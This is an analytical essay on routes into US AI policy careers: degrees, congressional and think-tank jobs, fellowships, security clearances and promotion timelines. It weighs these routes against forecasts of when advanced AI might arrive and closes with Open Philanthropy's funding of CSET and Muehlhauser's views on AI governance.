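A 2019 article by 80,000 Hours, revised in 2023, ranks seven ways to start a career in US AI policy. It puts a job at a leading AI company first and a government fellowship second, but calls the order highly uncertain and says it depends on the person. The article advises against two obvious routes. It says that people in entry-level agency jobs find it very hard to move up, and that people who join the military at first spend all their time on work unrelated to AI and have many ranks to climb, with many competitors for each.

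The table gives the basic terms of the other routes.

| Route | Usual entry requirement | Length | Money | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law degree (JD) | Bachelor's degree | 3 years | Student pays, often by borrowing | Open |
| Policy or security master's | Bachelor's degree | Usually 1 to 2 years | Student pays, less any scholarship | Open |
| Machine-learning degree | Strong mathematics and programming | 1 to 2 years for a master's, 5 or more for a PhD | Student usually pays for a master's; universities usually fund PhDs | Open |
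| Congressional staff work | No fixed requirement; often an internship | No fixed term | Salary, well below corporate pay | Open |
| Think-tank research | Bachelor's degree for assistants, often a graduate degree for researchers | No fixed term | Salary, or outside fellowship money | Open |
| TechCongress fellowship | Experience in technology | About 1 year | Stipend | Open |
| AAAS fellowship | Science PhD or engineering master's | 1 year, sometimes renewable | Stipend | Open |
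| Presidential Management Fellows | Recent advanced degree | 2 years | Federal salary | Closed in 2025 |
| Contracting for DARPA or IARPA | Technical skill, usually a clearance | No fixed term | Contractor's salary | Open |

### Degrees

For law, 80,000 Hours recommends Yale or Harvard, or possibly another of the top six schools. Three years' tuition at Yale or Harvard now costs more than $200,000, before living expenses and lost pay. A law degree lets a graduate enter government several grades higher than she otherwise would. Most federal office workers are paid on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. According to the federal careers site Go Government, new college graduates start at GS-5 to GS-7, while senior experts, managers and high-level policy staff are at GS-13 to GS-15. The Department of Transportation starts its honours attorneys, who work in Washington, at GS-11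 or GS-12, and they are eligible for promotion after a year.

The Justice Department promotes lawyers faster still. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney Salaries, Promotions, and Benefits*, an attorney who starts at GS-11 can reach GS-15 in three and a half years. A new lawyer who first clerks for a judge for two or three years qualifies to start at GS-13, so she gives up little rank by clerking. The department's *Entry-Level (Honors Program) and Experienced Attorneys* invites applications from students who finish law school between October 2025 and September 2026.

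Some parts of the department make lawyers wait longer for high grades or cap the grade of those who don't supervise anyone. A high grade also doesn't guarantee influence over policy, since a GS-15 trial lawyer may have senior pay without ever working on a question about AI. A law graduate who wants to shape policy would probably have to move to an office that writes rules or advises on them.

A master's in public policy, international relations or security studies takes less time and usually costs less. 80,000 Hours again recommends the top six schools. A master's graduate typically starts at GS-9. In a "career ladder" post, she can rise without competing for each promotion if she performs well and serves the minimum time in each grade. With a promotion every year, she would go through GS-11 and GS-12 to GS-13 in three years. After a two-year master's, she would reach GS-13 about five years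 after college, roughly when a law graduate on the Justice Department's fastest schedule would. The lawyer then has the advantage, because policy analysts usually have to compete for GS-14 posts.

The master's route also lost its best-known way in when the Presidential Management Fellows programme closed in 2025. The programme gave recent holders of advanced degrees a two-year federal job with training. The current career review by 80,000 Hours still mentions it as a way into White House offices, so it is worth checking that any recommended programme still exists.

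80,000 Hours did not know how to rank a machine-learning master's against the other options. It suggested a top-ten computer science department, ideally at a university with strong government links such as Carnegie Mellon, Harvard or MIT. A graduate who gives up on policy can do many other things with the degree. For anyone who could get into a top-ten PhD programme in machine learning, the charity thought technical safety research might be better than policy work, although it added that people who combine technical expertise with skill in government could be very valuable. A PhD takes at least five years, which is a long time to spend preparing for a policy job unless the person wants the research training for its own sake. But it qualifies its holder for the AAAS fellowship, which can shorten the next step into policy.

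### Congress and the think tanks

80,000 Hours generally prefers congressional work to a graduate-entry job in an agency, because it thinks people learn more and make better contacts in Congress. It recommends an internship during or after a master's, then a job with a member of Congress, and eventually a job on a committee's staff. In its current review, it advises choosing a member who is active on AI. Campaign work can also lead to a staff job if the candidate wins.

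The drawbacks are low pay, long hours and party politics. According to the revision, people who want to advance quickly in senior government roles often work up to 80 hours a week. Nearly all congressional jobs are partisan, and staff of the majority party generally have more influence, so staff can suddenly lose influence after an election even if they keep their jobs. Unlike most federal agencies, some offices can hire permanent residents who aren't yet citizens, but those jobs are even harder to get.

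Think tanks are more open to foreigners, and junior researchers there can publish under their own names and meet people from across the government. Formal requirements vary widely between institutions. In a sample of US think tanks, 53% of scholars at those founded before 1960 had PhDs, compared with 13% at those founded after 1980. Candidates who bring their own funding have a better chance. Open Philanthropy paid for people to take such posts, as did Horizon later, which trains technology fellows and places them in Washington.

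A think-tank job can lead to a senior post if the right party wins. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of assistant secretaries at the State Department came from think tanks, and at least 66 current or former Heritage Foundation employees had joined the Trump administration by January 2018. These figures don't measure how likely a think-tank researcher is to be appointed, and many of those assistant secretaries had presumably served in government before.

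Officials whom 80,000 Hours interviewed recommended another way to rise quickly, which works in any of these places. A newcomer finds someone who is advancing fast and may end up as the top official in the field, and becomes that person's trusted and indispensable assistant. The officials thought this could bring more influence, sooner, than almost any other route, but said it depends on luck in choosing a mentor.

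### Fellowships and contracting

TechCongress places people from the technology industry in congressional offices for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists and engineers for a similar period, mostly in federal agencies but also in Congress. Outside funders usually pay congressional fellows, so an office gains a specialist without spending its own budget. Fellows get experience and references but have no right to a permanent job afterwards.

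Congress still depends on this arrangement. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* was published in 2026, after two House members released a draft AI bill of almost 270 pages. It argues for building independent expertise inside Congress so that it relies less on fellows and briefings from industry. That reliance gives would-be fellows an opportunity, because an office with no AI specialist may give them serious work immediately, while a new agency employee may have to wait years for it.

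Contracting is the least familiar route. The research agencies DARPA and IARPA hire systems engineering and technical assistance contractors to help programme managers assess proposals and track research. According to 80,000 Hours, this work is a common stepping stone to becoming a programme manager, who often controls $10 million or more a year for research on new technology. DARPA's programme managers usually stay for only three to five years, so vacancies come up regularly. A programme manager can decide what kind of AI research the government funds, but has little direct say over how it regulates AI companies.

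The current review defines contracting more broadly, to include research organisations such as RAND. People often work at these organisations early in their careers or while their party is out of power, then move into government.

### How a security clearance works

Many of the most relevant posts in defence, intelligence and the White House require a security clearance. People can't apply for one on their own, because an agency or a contractor with classified work has to sponsor them for a particular job, usually after making a conditional offer. The main levels here are Secret and Top Secret, and intelligence work often also requires special access and a polygraph.

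The applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, foreign contacts, drug use, debts and any criminal record. Investigators then check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of these investigations. Finally, a trained official called an adjudicator weighs the findings and decides whether the applicant is eligible for access.

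The best official figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials that oversees the process. From January to March 2026, high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, took an average of 148 days, and moderate-risk cases, which include Secret, took 85. Both figures run from the agency's first request for information to the recorded decision. High-risk cases had taken 205 days in the previous quarter. The targets are 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 for moderate-risk cases.

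These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. For April to June 2026, the council also published averages for all cases, but only for the investigation stage. High-risk investigations took an average of 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days overall. If both averages cover the same group, the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, or seven months, for the investigation alone. An applicant with a complicated history should plan for an investigation of roughly that length.

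Contractors wait longer for a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, again for the fastest 90%. In another update, ClearanceJobs gives 243 days for Top Secret, made up of 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. An applicant can do little to shorten the decision stage, which takes more than half of the total time.

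None of these figures is very precise. GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the statistics for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that many were inaccurate or incomplete, partly because of a calculation error at DCSA. It also found that the official count omitted some of the time spent starting a case. For April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk investigations, while the council's main report gives 67.

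The council estimates that about 80% of people start work before the process ends, after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and the most informative records, although only about half of agencies had supplied data. From April to June 2026, this check took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts. New employees may still have to wait for the final decision before doing the classified part of the job.

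### What delays or sinks an application

The simplest cause of delay is a faulty application. In the same quarter, 2.9% of cases came back because of incomplete papers, missing fingerprints or a request for the wrong type of investigation, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping a record of ten years of foreign travel and home addresses, with the name of someone who can confirm each address.

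The more serious obstacles it lists are recreational drug use in the previous five years, dual citizenship, and many close friendships with foreign citizens, particularly those of countries hostile to the United States. None automatically disqualifies an applicant in every case. Under the government's guidelines, adjudicators must consider the whole person across thirteen areas of concern, including debt, criminal conduct and foreign influence. How recent the drug use was, and whether a foreign friend has ties to a government or could expose the applicant to pressure, can matter more than the drug use or friendship itself. Deliberately leaving something out is itself a ground for refusal, so an applicant who hides past drug use may be refused even if the drug use alone would not have ruled them out.

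These rules probably affect people in this field more than most, because AI research is international, many of its leading students in America come from China, and the effective altruism community grew up partly around Oxford. Someone who spends her twenties getting to know AI researchers, as the early guides advised, may form the foreign contacts that slow an investigation. She can reduce the difficulty by keeping good records and being candid, but if she avoided foreign colleagues altogether, she would miss much of the expertise that makes her useful.

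### How long promotion takes

The best evidence on senior careers comes from OPM's *2017 SES Onboarding Report*, which surveyed people who had joined the Senior Executive Service (SES) in roughly the previous two years. OPM sent the questionnaire to 1,996 new executives in December 2016, and 821 replied.

| Federal service before joining the SES | Share of new executives |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years | 54% |
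| 11 to 20 years | 28% |
| 6 to 10 years | 10% |
| 4 to 5 years | 3% |
| 1 to 3 years | 3% |
| Less than 1 year | Under 1% |
| None | Under 1% |

The typical new executive had served more than two decades, and only about one in six had served ten years or less. More than half were in their fifties. The survey covers only people who succeeded, so it doesn't measure how many others served just as long without promotion. The response rate was 41%, so the shares may also be off by a few points, though probably not by enough to change the overall pattern.

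In the survey, 13% of new executives came from outside the federal civil service, including 6% from the private sector and 1% from academia. Fewer than 1% had no earlier federal experience, so most of the outsiders must have served before, as civilians or in the military. Of the new executives, 68% said that somebody had actively recruited them. This supports the advice to build contacts, although agencies may simply recruit people whose work they already know.

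Committee jobs and political appointments have no such timetable, because they have no grades to pass through and no minimum years of service. A good patron or an election victory can make a person senior in months, and an election defeat can put her out of work just as fast. Any average for these posts would combine a few very quick rises with many people who never get one.

### A law graduate and an engineer

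A route's maturing time is the number of years from starting it to holding a post with real influence over policy. Both examples below begin in 2019, when 80,000 Hours published its advice. The law graduate is 22 and has just finished college. The engineer has about ten years' experience and applies for a one-year fellowship in Congress.

| Date | Law graduate | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Starts law school in the autumn | Decides in January and applies during the year |
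| 2020 | Second year of law school begins | Starts the fellowship in January |
| 2021 | Third year of law school begins | Takes a committee or agency job around January |
| 2022 | Graduates, passes the bar exam and joins an agency at GS-11 in the autumn | In post |
| Spring 2026 | Reaches GS-15 at the earliest | Five years in post |
| 2031 | Has nine years' service; could join the SES if she rises unusually fast | Could be a senior specialist or an appointee |
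| After 2042 | Has more than 20 years' service, like most new executives | Near the end of a long career |

How long the lawyer takes to reach an influential post depends on which posts count as influential. She could reach GS-15 less than seven years after starting law school, but only on the Justice Department's fastest schedule and perhaps without any say over policy. If she needs an SES post and has the same service record as most new executives, she will wait more than 23 years. An estimate of about 12 years assumes that she either joins the SES faster than roughly five in six of those who get there, or spends about five years at GS-15 and gains influence without becoming an executive. Twelve years is a reasonable target for a talented person with good contacts but optimistic for anyone else. The SES has also lost about a quarter of its members since September 2024, according to Congressional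 Research Service figures, so there are now fewer posts to rise into.

The engineer takes about two years to go from deciding to apply to holding a staff job in which she drafts or assesses AI policy, and she gains some influence earlier, as a fellow. Those two years exclude the ten she spent in engineering, which are the reason she is wanted, so a 22-year-old couldn't get there as fast this way. The lawyer also eventually gets a more powerful job, as a senior executive who decides some matters herself instead of advising the person who does.

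A five-month wait for a clearance is a small part of a 12-year plan and may overlap with the hiring process. For the engineer, who may need a clearance to move from Congress to the Pentagon, five months is about a fifth of her timetable. The fellowship might also not lead to a job, and a second attempt would add at least another year.

Even two years is too long for someone who starts only when an issue reaches the headlines. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025, gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody who was outside government that September could have finished a fellowship in time, or probably even obtained a Secret clearance. But Congress took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, according to the same guide.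 Several groups of fellows could have finished their programs in that time, and a fast-rising lawyer could nearly have completed the legal route.

### What people keep when they move

A degree lasts for life and appeals to both parties, but a clearance is less durable. When somebody leaves a cleared job, she loses access to classified information at once, but she can remain eligible for it, and the council's records include people in this position. If the gap is under about two years, a new employer can usually restore her access without a full new investigation. After a longer gap, she may have to repeat most of the process. Moving directly from one cleared job to another is much quicker, and the Defense Department takes about two days to accept an existing clearance for a move within the department.

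The government used to reinvestigate people in cleared posts every several years. It has replaced nearly all of these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated checks flag new arrests, debts or other concerns. Clearance holders therefore no longer need to renew on a fixed date, but they can come under review at any time.

Job protection depends on the type of appointment. A career executive removed from the Senior Executive Service for poor performance has a right to another civil service job at GS-15 or above, but one removed for misconduct does not. An agency can dismiss a political appointee at any time, and she has no such right. She keeps her contacts and reputation, but they are most useful while her party is in power, and even a past political donation can rule a person out of many jobs under the other party.

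Contacts and technical knowledge lapse less noticeably. Congressional staff turn over quickly, so after several years without upkeep, few of a person's contacts may still be in useful jobs, although some will have moved to better ones. An engineer who leaves industry knows the latest AI systems less well each year, whereas a lawyer's knowledge of procedure and how agencies work stays useful for decades.

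## What the advice assumed about when advanced AI would arrive

Whether 12 years of preparation is too long depends on when the government makes its important decisions about AI. 80,000 Hours gave no date for those decisions or for advanced AI, so readers had to infer one from passing remarks.

### Hints of a date

The summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the forum in January 2019 recommends building career capital in roles that "may one day" let people work on the most relevant areas of AI policy. The July 2023 version of the sentence omits "one day". The other clues about timing survive only in that revision, where 80,000 Hours expects AI to revolutionise whole sectors "in the coming decades" and warns readers that there may be no critical junctures relevant to AI during their careers. Someone who expected advanced AI within ten years would be unlikely to give a new graduate that warning.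 But 80,000 Hours also says that AI's long-term effects might become relevant to decisions soon, because the technology may advance rapidly. It seems to have had a career of ordinary length in mind, while allowing that advanced AI could arrive sooner.

The article's only number for when advanced AI would arrive is a median of 122 years until the full automation of human jobs. It appears in a footnote to a passage on climate change, unrelated to career planning, in which 80,000 Hours suggests that countries might coordinate more easily on AI if its harms looked likely to come sooner. 80,000 Hours compares the 122 years with projections that global temperatures will peak late this century at the earliest. But the estimate comes from a 2016 survey, so its median year is 2138, which doesn't support the idea that AI's harms would come sooner. The footnote was probably in the original article,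 because a newer edition of the survey existed by the time of the revision. 80,000 Hours doesn't mention there that other researchers in the same survey gave a median of only 45 years when asked about tasks instead of jobs.

### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI may arrive, ran the survey with three colleagues in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 (21%) replied. The respondents differed little from a sample of non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin, though people with strong views on the subject may still have been more likely to answer.

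Grace and colleagues asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for set numbers of years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

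For all tasks, the average curve reaches a 10% probability after 9 years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. For all jobs, it reaches 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122 years. Respondents who gave probabilities for set dates were asked about dates no more than 50 years ahead, so the 122-year figure depends partly on how the curves are extended beyond their answers. The curves are also based on the assumption that full automation will eventually happen, which some respondents may have doubted.

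Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), respondents asked when there would be an even chance of such AI gave a median of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. About a third of respondents said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when such AI would come.

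### Why tasks and jobs gave different dates

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random to different groups of experts, so no single group held both views. The groups should have been similar on average, so the gap must come from the questions. If a job is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job. The date for all jobs should then be no later than the date for all tasks, but in the survey it was 77 years later.

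The most likely cause is the order of the questions. Before the question about all jobs, respondents in that group estimated when four occupations would be automated. Those who named the number of years until a 50% chance gave medians of 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. They then thought of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and their median for it was 100 years. After that, few people would feel able to say that machines could do everything in 40. Their median for all jobs was 90 years, ten years sooner than for one of the last jobs, so their answers were inconsistent. The gap between all tasks and all jobs was even wider among respondents who gave probabilities for set dates. They gave all tasks a 10% chance within 20 years, and all jobs 0.01%.

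The LessWrong post *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, whose author worked at AI Impacts during two later rounds of the survey, considers several other explanations for the gap between the task and occupation forecasts and finds none completely satisfactory. One is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that some respondents may have thought of adoption when they read "labor", despite the instructions. Others may have taken "tasks" to mean mental work, or narrow and well-specified work, and "occupations" to include manual skill and vague responsibilities. The author's best guess is that the gap has to do with what people imagine a task to be, perhaps because the survey had just shown them easy examples. That may be right for the later rounds, but in 2016 the narrow examples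 seem to have come after the question about all tasks, and the gap was already there.

Someone planning a career in 2019 had better reasons to use 45 years than 122. The charity's definition of AGI, which covers only most economically valuable work, sets a lower bar than either survey question. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used a similar definition in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In a survey run mostly in autumn 2019, they asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Nearly 300 researchers gave a median of 2060, or 41 years. The answers about jobs were also less stable. Their median moved from 2138 to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023, while the median for tasks hardly moved before 2023.

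The surveys of the time suggested no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found 19 of them, going back to 1972. Most of the aggregate forecasts for advanced AI made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070, somewhat later than earlier forecasts. They also resurveyed respondents from 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, though that sample is too small to establish a real change. Forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the median year for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Researchers were therefore surprised by recent progress, at least in language, but didn't expect advanced AI any sooner.

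### What the strategy's own circle expected

Open Philanthropy had explained its view well before the 2019 advice. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this happening within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He considered this estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%.

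Karnofsky placed little weight on expert surveys because he thought respondents answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts or accounting for the field's rapid growth in money and people. He relied more on long conversations with three junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were his friends, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. His forecast was not especially radical, since the 2016 respondents also gave a 10% chance of automating all jobs within 20 years, and a 10% chance of automating all tasks in less than half that time. But Karnofsky's figure was a minimum, and he gave no median.

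Karnofsky added that Open Philanthropy could not have given AI such a high priority without this view. Much of the urgency therefore came from a less-than-even chance that advanced AI would arrive early, and a slow career is badly suited to that case. A law graduate who started in 2019 and took 12 years to reach an influential post would get there in 2031, with only five years of Karnofsky's period left.

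Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more detailed estimate between May 2019 and July 2020. In her draft report, she assumed that a transformative AI model would need to be roughly comparable to a human brain in the amount of computation it performs. She used scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the data it needs, to calculate how much computation training would take, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her median was about 2050, with a 10% chance by about 2032 and 60% by about 2064.

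These figures came too late to influence the January 2019 article. But when someone at the main funder examined the question closely, within two years of the advice, their estimate was only about a decade earlier than the surveys' estimate for tasks.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forecast to about 2040, with roughly a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that she now thought AI could have a transformative effect with fewer abilities. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems would speed up the remaining work. For example, if people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems working ten times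 as fast would need one. She also came to think that such systems would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training them might be cheaper. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products, which was some evidence for a later date.

The lower bar makes the 2016 survey harder to rely on. Its respondents were AI researchers, and they expected their own job to be among the last that machines would take over, later than truck driving, selling or surgery. If Cotra was right, AI research was the job whose automation mattered most for the timing of everything else.

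### The chance of being in place in time

A simple model turns these medians into odds for someone on a slow route. Suppose AI policy has one decisive moment, which has the same chance of coming each year until it comes, and an even chance of coming within *m* years. The chance that it is still ahead is then 1/2 after *m* years, 1/4 after 2*m* years, and 2^(−*t*/*m*) after *t* years.

The table applies this to the law graduate, with *t* = 12, and to the 20 senior people whom 80,000 Hours hoped for. The last column gives the chance that the moment falls between her 12th year and the end of a 40-year career.

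| Source of the median | *m* | Chance in any one year | Chance it is still ahead after 12 years | Average number of the 20 in place in time | Chance it falls in years 12 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, all jobs | 122 years | 0.6% | 0.93 | 19 | 0.14 |
| 2016 survey, all tasks | 45 years | 1.5% | 0.83 | 17 | 0.29 |
| Cotra in 2020 | 30 years | 2.3% | 0.76 | 15 | 0.36 |

On average, most of the 20 would be in place when advanced AI arrives under any of these forecasts. But if they all start in the same year and take equally long, either all of them will be ready or none will. With a median forecast of 30 years, there is about a 76% chance that all 20 are ready and a 24% chance that none are. The group could reduce the risk of having nobody ready only if some members took faster routes.

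The last column shows that long preparation is less safe than the 122-year figure makes it seem. With that median, the lawyer is almost certain to be in post before advanced AI arrives, but she also has an 80% chance of retiring before it does. In this model, 12 years of preparation works best if the median is about 16 years, and even then there is only a 42% chance that advanced AI arrives during her useful years. Anyone who really believed the footnote had a good reason to work on something else.

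### Where the model is too simple

Forecasters did not expect the same chance of advanced AI arriving every year, as the model assumes. The model still closely matches the survey of researchers. With a 45-year median, it reaches a 10% chance after about 7 years, compared with 9 in the survey. With a 122-year median, it takes about 19 years, compared with 20. It fits Cotra's 2020 forecast badly, because it reaches 10% in under 5 years, while she reached it only after about 12. On her figures, the lawyer had about a 90% chance of being in time, not 76%, and the average number in place would be 18, not 15.

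Cotra's 2022 figures are even less regular. They imply that, in each year transformative AI had not already arrived, the chance of it arriving was about 2% until 2030, 4% from then to 2036, 6% until 2040, and 2% in the following decade. One reason for the peak, given in the discussion under her post, is that spending on large training runs was growing quickly from a low base and would become hard to increase at the same rate once it had reached tens of billions of dollars. Being ready before the peak matters more under a forecast of this shape than under one with a constant yearly chance.

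The more serious problem is that all these medians are for the arrival of the technology, but what matters to an official is when policy is decided. A government may settle who regulates AI, what the regulator can inspect and how to treat foreign rivals long before machines can do every task. 80,000 Hours makes this point in advising people to spot policy traps early, because once they are obvious it is often too late. Flynn's warning about early choices that narrow later ones implies the same.

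If the decisive choice comes ten years before the AI it concerns, the AI must be more than 22 years away for the lawyer to be in time. Her chances then fall to 0.88, 0.71 and 0.60 for the three medians, and the average number in place falls to 18, 14 and 12. With a 20-year lead and a 30-year median, her chance is slightly less than half. The fall is smaller with Cotra's later-rising curve, which gives her a chance of roughly 0.7 for a ten-year lead. Nobody in 2019 could know how long the lead would be, and 80,000 Hours didn't estimate it.

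The model is too harsh in other ways. There may be several important decisions, so a person who misses one can still help with the next. A lawyer in her eighth year may also be useful, by drafting a rule or talking a superior out of a bad one. And people easily forget that a median is only the middle of a distribution. When *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported Cotra's revision on the forum, a reader asked Stein-Perlman to add "median" and the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

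### Who should have waited

The fast route takes an experienced engineer about two years. In the model, she is 2^(10/*m*) times as likely to be in time as the lawyer on the slow route, because she is ready ten years sooner. The lawyer's eventual post must be at least that many times as valuable to make up for the delay. The gap between policy and technology doesn't affect the comparison, since it lowers both chances in the same proportion.

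The factor is 1.17 with a median of 45 years and 1.26 with a median of 30. A senior official could easily do 26% more good than a staff member, so the patient plan was reasonable on the forecasts available in 2019, at least for someone who could expect to be ready in about 12 years. For someone who needs 23 years, as most new members of the Senior Executive Service do, the factor is 1.6 with a 30-year median, and the choice is less clear.

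The same calculation gives a different answer for people who already expected AI much sooner. If their median is ten years, the slow route must lead to a post twice as valuable, and if it is five years, four times as valuable. Even someone who gives equal weight to a 10-year and a 45-year median would put the chance of being in time at 63% after 12 years and 92% after two, so the later post must still be worth nearly 50% more.

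Such people should have taken the quickest route open to them and accepted a less senior job. For an engineer or a scientist with a doctorate, that meant a fellowship, and for a new graduate, a junior post at a think tank or in Congress. The charity also favored these routes in its ranking, though for reasons other than timing. In this model, if a graduate whose median forecast was ten years entered law school, there was about a one-in-five chance that the decisive moment would come before she finished her degree.

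## 2019 to 2022: the think tank and fellowships that placed people

In 2019 a scientist or engineer could already move quickly into policy work in Washington through the AAAS or TechCongress, but neither programme sought people who worried about AI's long-term effects. Open Philanthropy funded two more routes, a think tank from 2019 and its own fellowship, announced in 2021.

### A think tank at Georgetown

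In January 2019, the month 80,000 Hours published its advice, Open Philanthropy backed the opening of CSET at Georgetown University with $55 million over five years. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the intelligence research agency IARPA and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy thought defence and intelligence leaders respected him, and that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny said demand for AI policy analysis had "grown much faster than the supply".

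Several of his senior colleagues also had the credentials that the 2019 advice recommended spending years acquiring. Dewey Murdick had been a chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security, William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science at a CIA unit, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. A junior analyst at CSET could learn from them and meet others through them.

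Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant were close to Flynn's view of policy. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow, but thought the effects of any action would depend on details that were hard to foresee, so it funded good advice in general rather than a particular law. It also worried that national security officials equated technological superiority with safety, although a country can be far ahead and still suffer an accident or provoke an arms race. Its reservations were that useful advice might not yet be possible, that CSET might prompt premature regulation, and that much depended on Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

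CSET's analysts used large datasets to answer questions officials were asking. One team, led by Remco Zwetsloot, studied how the United States could get more AI scientists and engineers in government and industry. Others wrote about military AI, robotics patents and the supply chain for computer chips. According to CSET, its funding let researchers choose important topics without having to produce something for each short project. By the time of its large 2021 grant, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. It listed the White House and the National Security Commission on AI among the bodies that had cited its work, but the commission's citation is weaker evidence of influence because Matheny was a member.

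CSET announced the 2021 grant as $42 million, while Open Philanthropy records it as $38.92 million over three years. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, dates the grant to August. Adding the original $55 million and another $8 million from January 2021 brings the total to about $102 million on Open Philanthropy's figures and $105 million on CSET's. Murdick had succeeded Matheny as director by then, so the funder had evidently reconsidered and decided to continue. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, Murdick called the first grant "basically a risk" and the new one validation.

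From the start, one of CSET's goals was to prepare staff for "key roles within the policy community." Its analysts earned a salary while gaining the kind of career preparation that law students pay for. By CSET's account, former staff already worked at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress, and some current staff were serving as fellows in government.

The route was harder for engineers. Zwetsloot, who also helped recruit for CSET, met applicants who knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said hiring them was "really risky", and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the engineers, but found few programmes to send them to.

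### Why Muehlhauser paid for people before policies

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, had a different reason to want such a programme. He often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* gives the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risks or might favour developers in countries with lower safety standards. It also describes a hypothetical $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, which is worth 40 units. If the grant instead had a 30% chance of that benefit and a 10% chance of equally large harm, it would be worth only 20.

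Training people avoids some of this difficulty, because those who become officials can choose among policies later, when they know more. But officials then have to make the uncertain choice instead of the funder, and they may still choose badly.

In 2021 Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* in effect reported on the research Flynn had wanted people to wait for. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field and found very little consensus, perhaps less than a few years earlier. They disagreed even about whether faster progress in AI raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. He also thought there were too few people to fund. He guessed that a few thousand people worldwide saw themselves as primarily longtermist, meaning they prioritized humanity's long-run future, and only some of them had skills suited to AI policy.

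He still advised people to build credibility "over many years of dedicated service", and he suggested preparing for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that matter most for transformative AI. If one came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected technology and national security officials, especially in the United States and China, to make many of the decisions, along with leading AI companies and perhaps a few chip companies.

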